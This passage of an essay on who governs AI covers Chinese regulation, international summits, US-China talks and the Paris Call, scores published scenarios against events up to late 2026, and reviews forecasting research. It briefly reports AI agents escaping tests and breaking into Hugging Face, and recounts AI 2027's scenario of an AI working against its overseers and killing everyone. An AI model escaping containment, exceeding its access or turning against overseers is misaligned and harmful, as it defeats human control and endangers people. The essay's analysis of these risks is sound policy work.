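A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first test it, submit the results and wait for the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) to register the service. This registration works as a licence, because the company cannot launch without it, though officials call it a filing. The tests mainly cover content. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, starting with breaches of "core socialist values", and requires at least 2,000 test questions. By March 2025 the CAC had registered 346 services. In mid-2026 Beijing and Shanghai were announcing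 new registrations two or three at a time, according to headlines on the page of Yicai's *在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026).

The CAC and six other bodies wrote these rules much faster than the EU wrote its AI Act. They published a draft in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out, and the final version took effect that August. But the final rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. This exemption may leave the same gap for internal research as the one in the EU's Act.

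Economic officials at the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning body) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology give priority to getting factories, hospitals and offices to adopt AI. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets a target of over 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. Local governments compete to attract AI companies with subsidies, vouchers for computing time and new data centres. Many of these data centres reportedly stood idle in early 2025.

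Private companies build China's best models. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and others release many of theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The government can forbid future releases, but it cannot recall models that people abroad have already downloaded. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that closed American models had refused to help his team during the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, and that the team used an open Chinese model instead (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

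### The distance to the American frontier

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. Chinese models were still some months behind in late 2026. The comparison covers only released models, and American companies have stronger unreleased ones.

A seven-month gap would matter much more in an intelligence explosion. If the leading American company began to progress ten times as fast as now and Chinese companies did not, seven months later the gap would equal almost six years of progress at today's pace. Chinese companies could narrow it by stealing an American model or training their own on its answers, but only if they could get access to it. The Chinese government would therefore matter most if the speed-up were moderate or started in both countries at about the same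 time. After a sudden American breakthrough, it would have less influence over the technology but would still have an army, nuclear weapons and the ability to blockade Taiwan.

### Whether the state would take direct charge

Analysts disagree about what China's leaders would do if they came to see AI as decisive. Some expect a state-run project, partly because China's scarce advanced chips are spread among rival companies, and pooling them would allow one much larger training run. The Communist Party also has a precedent in the programme that built China's nuclear bomb and first satellite.

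Others doubt that the government would take over AI development. Official plans are mostly about spreading AI through the economy, which suggests that leaders see it as a general industrial technology rather than a race to a single breakthrough. The most capable engineers work for private companies and might be less productive under a ministry. China's idle data centres also suggest that official planning has worked poorly.

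The Chinese state can control a company without owning it. In November 2020, regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's public share offering two days before trading was due to begin. In 2021, a state-backed firm bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which gave it the right to appoint one of three directors. In 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. A Chinese court or legislature is unlikely to delay such an order the way Judge Lin did in Anthropic's case.

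China's leaders therefore have both formal and real authority over its AI companies, as long as they know what to ask for. Aghion and Tirole's model, in which real authority depends on information, applies here too. If a company's engineers saw that their AI had begun to speed up its own improvement, leaders could respond only if the news reached senior officials who understood it, and the company might have reasons to keep it quiet. Leaders seem more likely to issue a series of orders about chips, releases and staff than to take over a company formally, at least until they are convinced that AI will decide the balance of power.

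### The summits

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It got the United States and China to sign the same declaration, which said that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Later summits had more participants and gave safety less attention.

| Meeting or body | Who took part | What they agreed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | To work together on understanding frontier risks | Britain and the US set up AI safety institutes; Yoshua Bengio led an international scientific report |
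| Seoul, May 2024 | Governments and 16 companies, including China's Zhipu | Companies would publish safety policies and halt work on a model if they could not control severe risks | Most published a policy; each company judges its own compliance |
| Network of safety institutes, November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU, but not China | To share methods for testing models | Joint tests; in 2025 the network took a new name without the word "safety" |
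| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 signers, including China; the US and Britain declined | To make AI open, inclusive and sustainable | Little on frontier safety |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Almost 90 signers, including the US and China | Voluntary cooperation, mainly on access and economic benefits | Switzerland agreed to host the next summit |

None of these agreements is legally binding. The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights and democracy, and governments do not have to apply it to national security.

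The most useful products of the summits have been government institutes with technical staff. Britain's institute tests frontier models before release, so its staff can tell ministers what the models do without relying entirely on the companies. Any later agreement would need people with this skill. But the institutes depend on companies for access to the models, and none can stop a release.

### The United Nations

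The UN's members agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting on AI governance. The General Assembly settled the terms in August 2025 and appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against the appointments. The panel summarises evidence but may not recommend policies, and its mandate excludes military AI. Its first report was ready for the first of the regular meetings, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026.

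Every UN member can speak at the Dialogue, but none is required to act afterwards. Just before it opened, Chatham House argued that shared risks require at least some global monitoring, information-sharing and emergency contacts, and that none of these can work without the United States and its AI companies. The Trump administration, however, prefers to deal with countries one at a time.

The Security Council can bind all UN members, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. On 23 September it heard from Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Bengio. According to Roytburg, Amodei proposed starting with small commitments every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then building ways for governments to check on one another, and then setting up a worldwide alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said that OpenAI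 had slowed its development before and would do so again. The day before the meeting, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a worldwide framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). They could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Guterres can call for negotiations but cannot make any country join them. As of early December, no major power had publicly accepted his deadline.

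### China's own organisation

China proposed a world AI organisation in July 2025 and launched it a year later as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. It has 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg explains that China presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI that a few American companies would otherwise dominate. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology.

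The organisation could affect which models poorer countries adopt and whose technical standards they follow. It is less likely to restrain frontier development, because the leading American companies are based outside its member countries and many members joined to get more AI. It might still give China votes and allies in a later UN negotiation.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese diplomats first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China announced an AI dialogue afterwards without giving a date, and the United States issued no matching statement, as CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted at the time. The visit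 also produced new bodies to manage trade, but CFR, an American think tank, expected them to leave AI and chips "outside the room".

On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks excluded chip export controls. China's commerce ministry later called the talks the first AI dialogue and placed them under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Finance and trade officials ran the talks, probably because they already met regularly, whereas an observer in 2024 would have expected diplomats and security officials to do so.

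On 24 September Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". A day later the White House announced a continuing dialogue with China and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical, though the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

Few details of the channel are public. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

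Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called more generally for coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. It doesn't mention a military agreement. Five days after the meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the next round of the AI dialogue as due that month. Gilad Abiri, who wrote the article, wants the two governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

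### The Paris Call

President Macron of France gathered about 50 participants, in Paris and online, on 9 November. Six governments, ten companies and four research and advocacy groups signed the resulting Paris Call that day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined by the next day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

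Some promises in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) are much stronger than others. Developers commit to having a way to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use", which covers the internal work that the European and Chinese rules may miss. They will support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On serious incidents, the signers only recognise the value of better reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The text sets no deadlines or penalties.

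*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the French safety group CeSIA's complaint that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. The complaint is fair, although a public promise gives employees and journalists something to hold a company to. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 (Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026)). The United States and China are both members, so they would at least have to respond.

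### The case for expecting such bodies to matter

An AI agent that escapes from a laboratory in California can break into computers in any country, and a foreign government that sees the break-in may take it for an attack. That suspicion would be reasonable, since Trump said after the May summit that he and Xi had discussed each country's cyberattacks on the other. A working channel between the two governments could let one explain the accident before the other retaliated.

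International bodies could also make possible a slowdown that neither power would risk alone. Suppose each government scores the outcomes 10 if both limit their AI, 8 if it races while the other holds back, 4 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. These invented scores represent a government that fears an uncontrolled race more than it wants to win one. If it thinks the other will keep to the limit with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Holding back is better only if *p* is above two-thirds, and inspectors could raise *p* past that point without punishing anyone.

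Guterres made a similar argument in September when he said that isolated pauses nobody can verify would not solve the problem (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). But verification is enough only if both governments prefer stopping together to racing alone. If they preferred racing alone, each would race even if it were certain the other had stopped, and the agreement would need a threat of punishment for breaking it. Trump's statements about preserving American leadership suggest that his administration may be closer to preferring to race alone.

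### The case against

International bodies have few powers of their own, and the countries with the most capable AI often stay away from negotiations. When they do attend, they tend to weaken the text of the agreement. The Baruch Plan failed even though the United States had proposed it.

Procedure is also slow. The UN's scientific panel took 22 months to produce a report. If progress were ten times faster, 22 months would bring as much of it as 18 years do at today's pace. Even the incident channel, which needed only two governments, took more than four months from China's announcement of a dialogue in May to an agreement in September. Finishing a framework within Guterres's year would be a remarkable achievement for the UN, but it might still be too late.

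These objections are strong against an international organisation taking charge during an intelligence explosion, but weaker against smaller roles. For example, two leaders can use a telephone line within minutes if their officials set it up beforehand. Smaller countries also have some leverage outside the formal bodies. The Netherlands, which signed the Paris Call, controls exports of ASML's chipmaking machines, and Japan makes other equipment that chip factories need. Both countries could make supplies conditional on safety rules, though this would take years to have an effect and would anger Washington if it targeted American companies.

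### What would change the balance

A serious accident could greatly speed up negotiations. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments negotiated a treaty requiring countries to warn one another about nuclear accidents, and it took effect six months after the explosion. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had a staff and had published guidelines on the subject the year before. The treaty is a close parallel to the US–China channel, since both concern warnings rather than limits on the technology. But an AI accident might also slow negotiations by making governments more suspicious, especially if they could not tell whose system had caused it or whether it was deliberate.

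A reliable way to check compliance with limits would matter more in the long run. Inspectors could probably count the chips in large data centres and monitor their electricity use, but it is much harder to tell whether the chips are running a permitted chatbot or improving the next model. Researchers are working on methods that would prove what a chip has computed without revealing a company's secrets, but neither government has agreed to use them.

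The balance would also shift if either government came to believe it could lose control of its own AI. That government would then have a reason to limit its companies even if the other did not, and an agreement would be much easier to reach. Fudan University (2026) considers the long-term prospects for cooperation promising, but the two governments still disagree about chips, and each hopes to lead. They would probably have to change their minds before the fastest progress began, because after that the leader would have more to gain from continuing and less time to negotiate.

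## What published scenarios predicted, and what has happened

Several people have published dated predictions of which institutions would take charge of AI, and some of those dates have passed. In two well-known scenarios, the US government and one or a few companies play the leading role. In a rival essay, that role belongs to the ordinary firms and regulators that handle most new technology.

### A government project by 2027 or 2028

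In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He was mainly describing what he expected to happen, though he also thought a government project was the least bad option.

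Aschenbrenner predicted that as models improved, scientists, executives and officials would gradually agree that superintelligence was near. Frightening demonstrations, such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself or helping a novice make a biological weapon, would speed this up, as would the discovery that China had infiltrated American AI companies. Officials would then see superintelligence as a decisive weapon and refuse to leave it with a start-up. Aschenbrenner compares this with March 2020, when within a few weeks the United States went from dismissing Covid to shutting down, and Congress approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP.

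He thought the companies might "voluntarily" merge, or form a joint venture with cloud providers and the government, and work for the Pentagon roughly as Boeing does, so the military would not necessarily employ the researchers itself. In his scenario, Congress would supply trillions of dollars for chips and power, allied democracies would join, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expected the mood in Washington to become somber around 2026 or 2027, an intelligence explosion to be under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence to exist by 2030.

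*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) compares these predictions with events up to May 2026. Most of the technical ones had come true or were on course. For example, Aschenbrenner had predicted that models would improve by using more computation before they answered, and that a shortage of electricity would limit data centres. Most of the political ones had not come true. The companies had not merged, Congress had not voted trillions and no coalition of democracies had formed. Aschenbrenner had argued against building the most important data centres in the Gulf states, but the Trump administration approved the sale of 70,000 advanced chips to companies there.

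The idea of a project did gain some official support. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". In November 2025 Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which borrowed the language of the Manhattan Project. But Dubach points out that the mission put the Energy Department's laboratories to work applying AI to science and left the AI companies independent.

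Some of the events that Aschenbrenner expected to lead to the project have happened, but so far the project has not followed. In 2026 officials became alarmed at how well Anthropic's Mythos models could find software weaknesses, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. As he had predicted, the executive branch acted quickly and on security grounds, but it used an export order that lasted 18 days and informal requests to companies rather than starting the project.

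*Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026), whose author used Claude for much of the research and drafting, grades the prediction of a government project "open" because the deadline has not passed. It grades as clearly wrong the prediction that open models would fade while American companies' secrets gave them a lasting lead. By mid-2026 the best models from DeepSeek and Alibaba were only three to six months behind the American frontier and much cheaper.

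The case for a project is weaker if China can match American models within months, because locking those models up then achieves less. One reader objected that Chinese models were still too far behind to make an arms race less urgent. That objection is stronger in an intelligence explosion, when a lead of a few months could be worth years of progress at today's pace.

### A leading company, the White House and a Chinese state project

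In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) tell a more detailed story, which they tested in about 25 tabletop exercises. A fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and pulls ahead of its American rivals, which start three to nine months behind. OpenBrain's leaders matter because they control the best AI, and the White House matters because it is almost the only body that can still stop them. OpenBrain therefore keeps officials informed and accepts government contracts, through which the government gradually gains control.

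The scenario dates the main steps:

- **Mid-2026:** China's leader begins to nationalise AI research. Over the next year the best researchers join a group led by the country's top AI company, with a vast new data centre at a nuclear power station.
- **Late 2026:** The Pentagon quietly expands its contracts with OpenBrain.
- **February 2027:** The president considers nationalising OpenBrain but puts it off. China steals its best model, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team.
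- **August 2027:** Officials plan to use the Defense Production Act if America's lead is threatened. They would give rival companies' data centres to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%.
- **October 2027:** After a whistleblower's leak, officials and company leaders form an Oversight Committee, which has to decide whether to keep using an AI that may be working against them.

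The story then splits into two endings, according to the scenario's summary. In one, the company keeps racing, and its AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the government pools the leading projects' computing power, and researchers build a superintelligence that obeys the committee, whose members gain control over humanity's future. Before the split, Congress issues subpoenas, allied governments hold summits and rival companies ask for regulation, but none of this changes the outcome. Courts hardly appear in the scenario, but in reality a single judge suspended much of the government's campaign against Anthropic in 2026.

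Lifland says in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team tried to show what it thought most likely on large matters such as government involvement, but that many of the details were individually unlikely. It is therefore fair to score the scenario on which institutions take control, but less fair on details such as the exact form of a committee.

In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions for 2025 and found that measures such as revenue, computing power and test scores had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. But OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a prediction of $18 billion. Their clearest error about institutions was predicting a single leader, when the top American companies were only zero to two months apart.

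Lifland explained to AXRP that when the team began writing in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, mostly because it had started using very large amounts of computing power before its competitors. By publication the race looked closer, but changing the number of leading companies would have meant reworking the whole story. He thinks the team could have predicted a close race if it had foreseen that computing power would be spread among several companies.

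If there were several leading companies, more people would hold some power and could check one another. The public would probably also see new models sooner. But the companies would be racing each other as well as China, and might take more risks. Lifland adds that a company with the government's favour could probably crush rivals whose AI was nearly as good. The events of 2026 count somewhat against Lifland's claim. The Pentagon dropped Anthropic and signed an agreement with OpenAI, yet Anthropic stayed at the frontier and sold shares to the public that November. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a follow-up scenario from AI Futures Project, has three rival American companies, each with government security staff.

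By August 2026 the authors put the pace of progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's. They had described China's technical position fairly well but misjudged what its leaders would do about it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they judged that the Communist Party had not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario had predicted. They wrote that they are not China experts but would probably have heard about a merger. Their estimates that China had about 12% of the world's AI computing power and was about six months behind still seemed reasonable.

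AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that could replace a company's human programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Since August, the team has assumed in its forecasts that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. It no longer accounts for any delay that governments might cause, so it doesn't estimate how much institutions will matter. The team has also begun recommending policy. It published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 and proposals for American regulation in August, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September.

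### Slow spread through existing institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as *AI 2027*. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to resemble electricity or the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting them. Laboratories may invent quickly, but a hospital has to test a product, retrain its staff and satisfy regulators. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around them.

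In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, the institutions that matter are the ones that decide how people use AI, such as employers, courts and the regulators of medicine or transport. These institutions would have time to learn from mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore oppose restricting powerful models to a few trusted organisations, and prefer to strengthen society's defences against misuse.

Events up to late 2026 partly support Narayanan and Kapoor. The officials who constrained AI companies mostly worked for existing bodies with existing powers, such as the Commerce Department and the attorneys general of Delaware and California. But they acted on the companies and their models, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on regulating uses. The EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses but began to enforce its rules on models.

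Some AI companies have adopted AI quickly, as the rise of AI-written code at Anthropic shows. This is consistent with the argument about hospitals, because a software company faces fewer obstacles. But an intelligence explosion would require rapid adoption only in AI research, so slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent one.

Later in 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor and several contributors to *AI 2027* published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until much stronger systems arrived, and that such systems would not be normal if companies built and deployed them soon. They also agreed that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They therefore disagreed mainly about whether such systems would come soon. If they did, both sides would expect ordinary regulation not to be enough.

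The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) predicts that existing regulators will lose their importance. In its scenario, the US government hardly changes, and cheap AI overwhelms courts with lawsuits and agencies with more activity than they can track. People therefore turn to private arbitration, private security and company-run safety schemes. The essay compares this with New York's taxis, whose share of trips fell from about 90% to 10% in five years as companies such as Uber replaced city licensing with their own ratings.

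The essay predicted that AI agents would leak onto the internet by 2027 and that governments would respond by nationalising computing and telecommunications. Agents escaped from OpenAI's tests in July 2026, but governments did not then nationalise either industry. The essay predicts that courts and agencies will decline in the 2030s, so its main claim remains untested.

Anthropic's scenario paper *2028 AI leadership* gives American policymakers the decisive role. They either tighten export controls and keep a lead over China, or fail to act and lose it. Anthropic would gain from limits on its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to treat the paper with caution. The paper gives less attention to Beijing's choices, although in 2026 Beijing kept out most of the H200 chips that Washington had approved.

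### Errors about timing and errors about institutions

The table shows which predictions had come due by early December 2026.

| Prediction | Due | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| One American company leads by 3–9 months (*AI 2027*) | Late 2025 | Wrong: the lead was 0–2 months |
| China begins to merge its AI companies into a state-led group (*AI 2027*) | Mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| The Pentagon expands its work with the leading company (*AI 2027*) | Late 2026 | Partly right: it signed with OpenAI, but shut out Anthropic |
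| Washington becomes frightened of AI (Aschenbrenner) | 2026 or 2027 | Partly right, with a year left |
| An American government AGI project exists (Aschenbrenner) | 2027 or 2028 | Too early to score |
| Officials and executives run the leading company together (*AI 2027*) | October 2027 | Too early to score |
| Existing firms and regulators absorb AI (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Over decades | Too early to score |

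A scenario can be right about which institutions will act but wrong about when. Suppose political events also move at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. China's nationalisation, predicted for about 15 months after publication, would then come after 20 months (15 ÷ 0.75), in December 2026. The Oversight Committee would move from 30 months to 40, or August 2028. Slow technical progress can therefore explain why there is no Chinese project yet, but only for a little longer. *AI 2027* will probably have been wrong about what the Chinese state would do if there is still no such project by the middle of 2027.

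But political events do not necessarily move at the same pace as technology. In the scenario, the *New York Times* publishes leaked safety warnings in October 2027. The real newspaper reported about a year earlier, in September 2026, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings. Staff resigned and public concern rose, but the government did not take a role in managing OpenAI.

Outsiders may never be able to check some predictions. Aschenbrenner warned that American companies would leak crucial AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). *America's Superintelligence Project* asserts that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every frontier company. If the spying succeeded, neither side would have much reason to announce it.

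### Baum's lists of AGI projects

Another way to test foresight is to look at old lists of organisations trying to build general AI. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, counted 45 such projects in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017). In 2020, he updated the survey with McKenna Fitzgerald and Aaron Boddy, and they found 72 active projects.

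The 2017 survey named DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project as the three largest general AI projects. OpenAI and Google's DeepMind are still among the leaders. The Human Brain Project, a European effort to simulate the brain, had a total budget of about €607 million, about €406 million of it from the EU. It ended in 2023 and never became a serious competitor in general AI. Among the smaller American projects, Uber's AI laboratory closed in 2020, and Alphabet bought the robotics company Vicarious in 2022.

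The three companies with the strongest public models in late 2026 are OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Both surveys include the first two but not Anthropic, which was founded in 2021. They also don't include xAI or DeepSeek, both founded in 2023. Someone who used the 2020 list to decide whom to regulate or advise would have found two of the three current leaders among its 72 names.

Baum wasn't trying to predict winners, and three leaders are too few to give a reliable success rate. The surveys were more informative about types of institution. Most projects belonged to companies or universities, and few had clear military connections. Companies now lead and armed forces still do not, but universities have largely stopped competing to train the biggest models because they cannot afford to.

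### One state-led project or several private ones

People who predict that a government will take charge often argue that it should. They disagree with others about whether one state-led project would be safer than several private ones.

Aschenbrenner gives three main reasons for a single project. A private company probably cannot protect its models from a determined foreign state without help from intelligence agencies. Competing companies may be afraid to pause for safety tests, while a single project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to run them. And he would rather trust constitutional checks that have lasted for centuries than a chief executive, especially since OpenAI's special governance structure failed the first time it was needed, in 2023.

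William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are more worried about a few people gaining too much power. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they name politicians and the chief executives of AI companies among those with the most power over how superintelligence develops. They think AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years, while human thought and official timetables would speed up much less. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. They want to make these leaders more competent and accountable, spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and keep frontier AI available to many parties.

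In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson conclude that centralising development would probably be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. Part of the disagreement is about whether the checks within government would survive. One check Aschenbrenner cites is that generals can refuse illegal orders, but a government with obedient AI would need fewer generals. A private company with the same AI would also need fewer employees who might object, so keeping AI private does not remove the danger. Having several companies helps only if none gets far ahead.

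A single project might also bring less security than its supporters hope. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* asks which difficult step the US government could stop China from reproducing. The software that turns a model into a useful agent is fairly easy to copy. The essay suggests that AI may be more like electricity than a bomb, because it has to be combined with other things to make a weapon. If so, secrecy around one laboratory would protect only part of what makes a country powerful.

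Gradual government control without ownership lies between the two. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that the US government would probably increase its control over AI companies through a series of measures, such as security requirements, contracts and export controls, while leaving them privately owned. Aschenbrenner's comparison with Boeing is close to this, and the government in *AI 2027* also gains control mostly by contract.

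Soft nationalisation is the forecast that best fits the events of 2026. Officials constrained AI companies through an export order, informal requests and contract terms, without buying any of them. But it is also the easiest forecast to satisfy, since almost any new restriction counts as a step towards control.

Under gradual control, several companies remain and can still check one another, and officials can reverse a measure that turns out badly. Gradual control also leaves the companies racing, and it may give officials a lot of power without clear public rules. Full nationalisation would normally require Congress to vote to approve money to pay the owners. Officials did not need such a vote for the export order or for their requests to OpenAI.

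## Experiments and rankings that tested predictions about institutions

Each published AI scenario is the work of a few people, and most of the dates in them have not arrived yet. In other fields, researchers have compared hundreds or thousands of predictions about institutions with what happened.

### A ranking of countries before the pandemic

In October 2019, about two months before doctors in Wuhan reported the first cases of COVID-19, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index. The index, developed with the Economist Intelligence Unit, ranked 195 countries by how prepared they were for an epidemic.

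Researchers used public documents to answer 140 questions about each country, such as whether it had laboratories that could test for dangerous diseases. They grouped the answers into six categories: prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and political and other risks. A weighted average gave each country a score out of 100.

The United States ranked first with a score of 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9, while the average country scored about 40. Both then had high death rates in the first year of the pandemic. New Zealand, which ranked 35th, had about 25 COVID-19 deaths in 2020.

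The United States had scored 98.2 on the index for detecting and reporting epidemics. In February 2020 its public health agency sent out test kits that did not work properly, and federal rules at first kept other laboratories from using their own tests. For several weeks the country could not use most of its excellent laboratories. The index could not measure how officials would use the resources it counted.

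Early studies found that this problem was general. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' scores on the index with their COVID-19 deaths per million in the first half of 2020. The correlation was +0.31, so countries with better scores tended to have somewhat more deaths. A separate rating based on World Health Organization evaluations had a correlation of +0.37. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, reached a similar conclusion about the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

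But rich countries with high scores have older populations, and the virus was far more likely to kill old people. These countries also record deaths more completely, and the epidemic reached many of them early. In *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022) attribute much of the strange result to these differences.

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* applies the corrections one at a time. For countries with similar incomes, the table shows how much the death rate 300 days after each country's first case changed with every 10% increase on the index.

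| Death rate used | Change for every 10% on the index | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 3% higher | 7% lower to 14% higher |
| Corrected for missing data | 7% lower | 17% lower to 4% higher |
| Corrected for missing data and age | 10% lower | 19% lower to no change |

After 100 days, the fully corrected figure was 16% lower (range 5% to 25%). The index did contain some information about how countries would do, but this showed only after two corrections.

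The result also depended on when it was measured. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, studied the larger EU countries and Britain without these corrections. The correlation was +0.52 early on, disappeared by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021. Vaccines were available by then, so the last figure may partly reflect how well countries obtained and delivered them.

The corrections are reasonable, and a careful forecaster could have thought of them in 2019, when it was well known that countries differ in the age of their populations and the quality of their records. But researchers chose them after seeing the results, which makes it easier to find the relation they expected. The relation is also an average, so it is a poor guide to any one country. A correlation of −0.55 means that the scores account for about 30% of the variation in death rates (0.55² ≈ 0.30). The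 United States ranked first, and anyone who had relied on its government to handle the pandemic best for that reason would still have been wrong.

### Predicting decisions in real disputes

The index was about how well institutions would perform. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) tested whether people can predict what the parties to a dispute will decide.

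The researchers described eight real conflicts, choosing obscure ones or disguising them so that nobody would recognise them. In one, nurses were striking for equal pay, and in another a company was attempting a hostile takeover. Only one involved countries, which were preparing for war. Participants read a description and chose from three to six possible outcomes. For the takeover, the options were that it failed, the buyer got only the mobile phone business, it succeeded at about the price offered, or it succeeded at a much higher price.

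Green and Armstrong sent the conflicts to specialists, such as industrial relations experts for the labour disputes, and collected 106 forecasts. They also paid university students to make 169 forecasts. Random guesses would have been right 28% of the time. The students were right 29% of the time and the experts 32%, a difference from guessing that could easily be due to chance. None of the eight experts who forecast the takeover got it right, while 73% of those who forecast the nurses' strike did.

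Neither more experience nor more confidence meant better forecasts. Specialists with less than five years in conflict management were right 36% of the time, compared with 29% for those with more. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that 68 forecasts made with high confidence were right 28% of the time, compared with 41% for 35 made with low confidence.

Green and Armstrong suggest that such conflicts are too complicated to think through, because each side keeps reacting to the other. Experts also get little practice and poor feedback. A negotiator may see only a few major disputes in a career, and may have moved on before the outcome is clear.

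### Structured analogies and role-play

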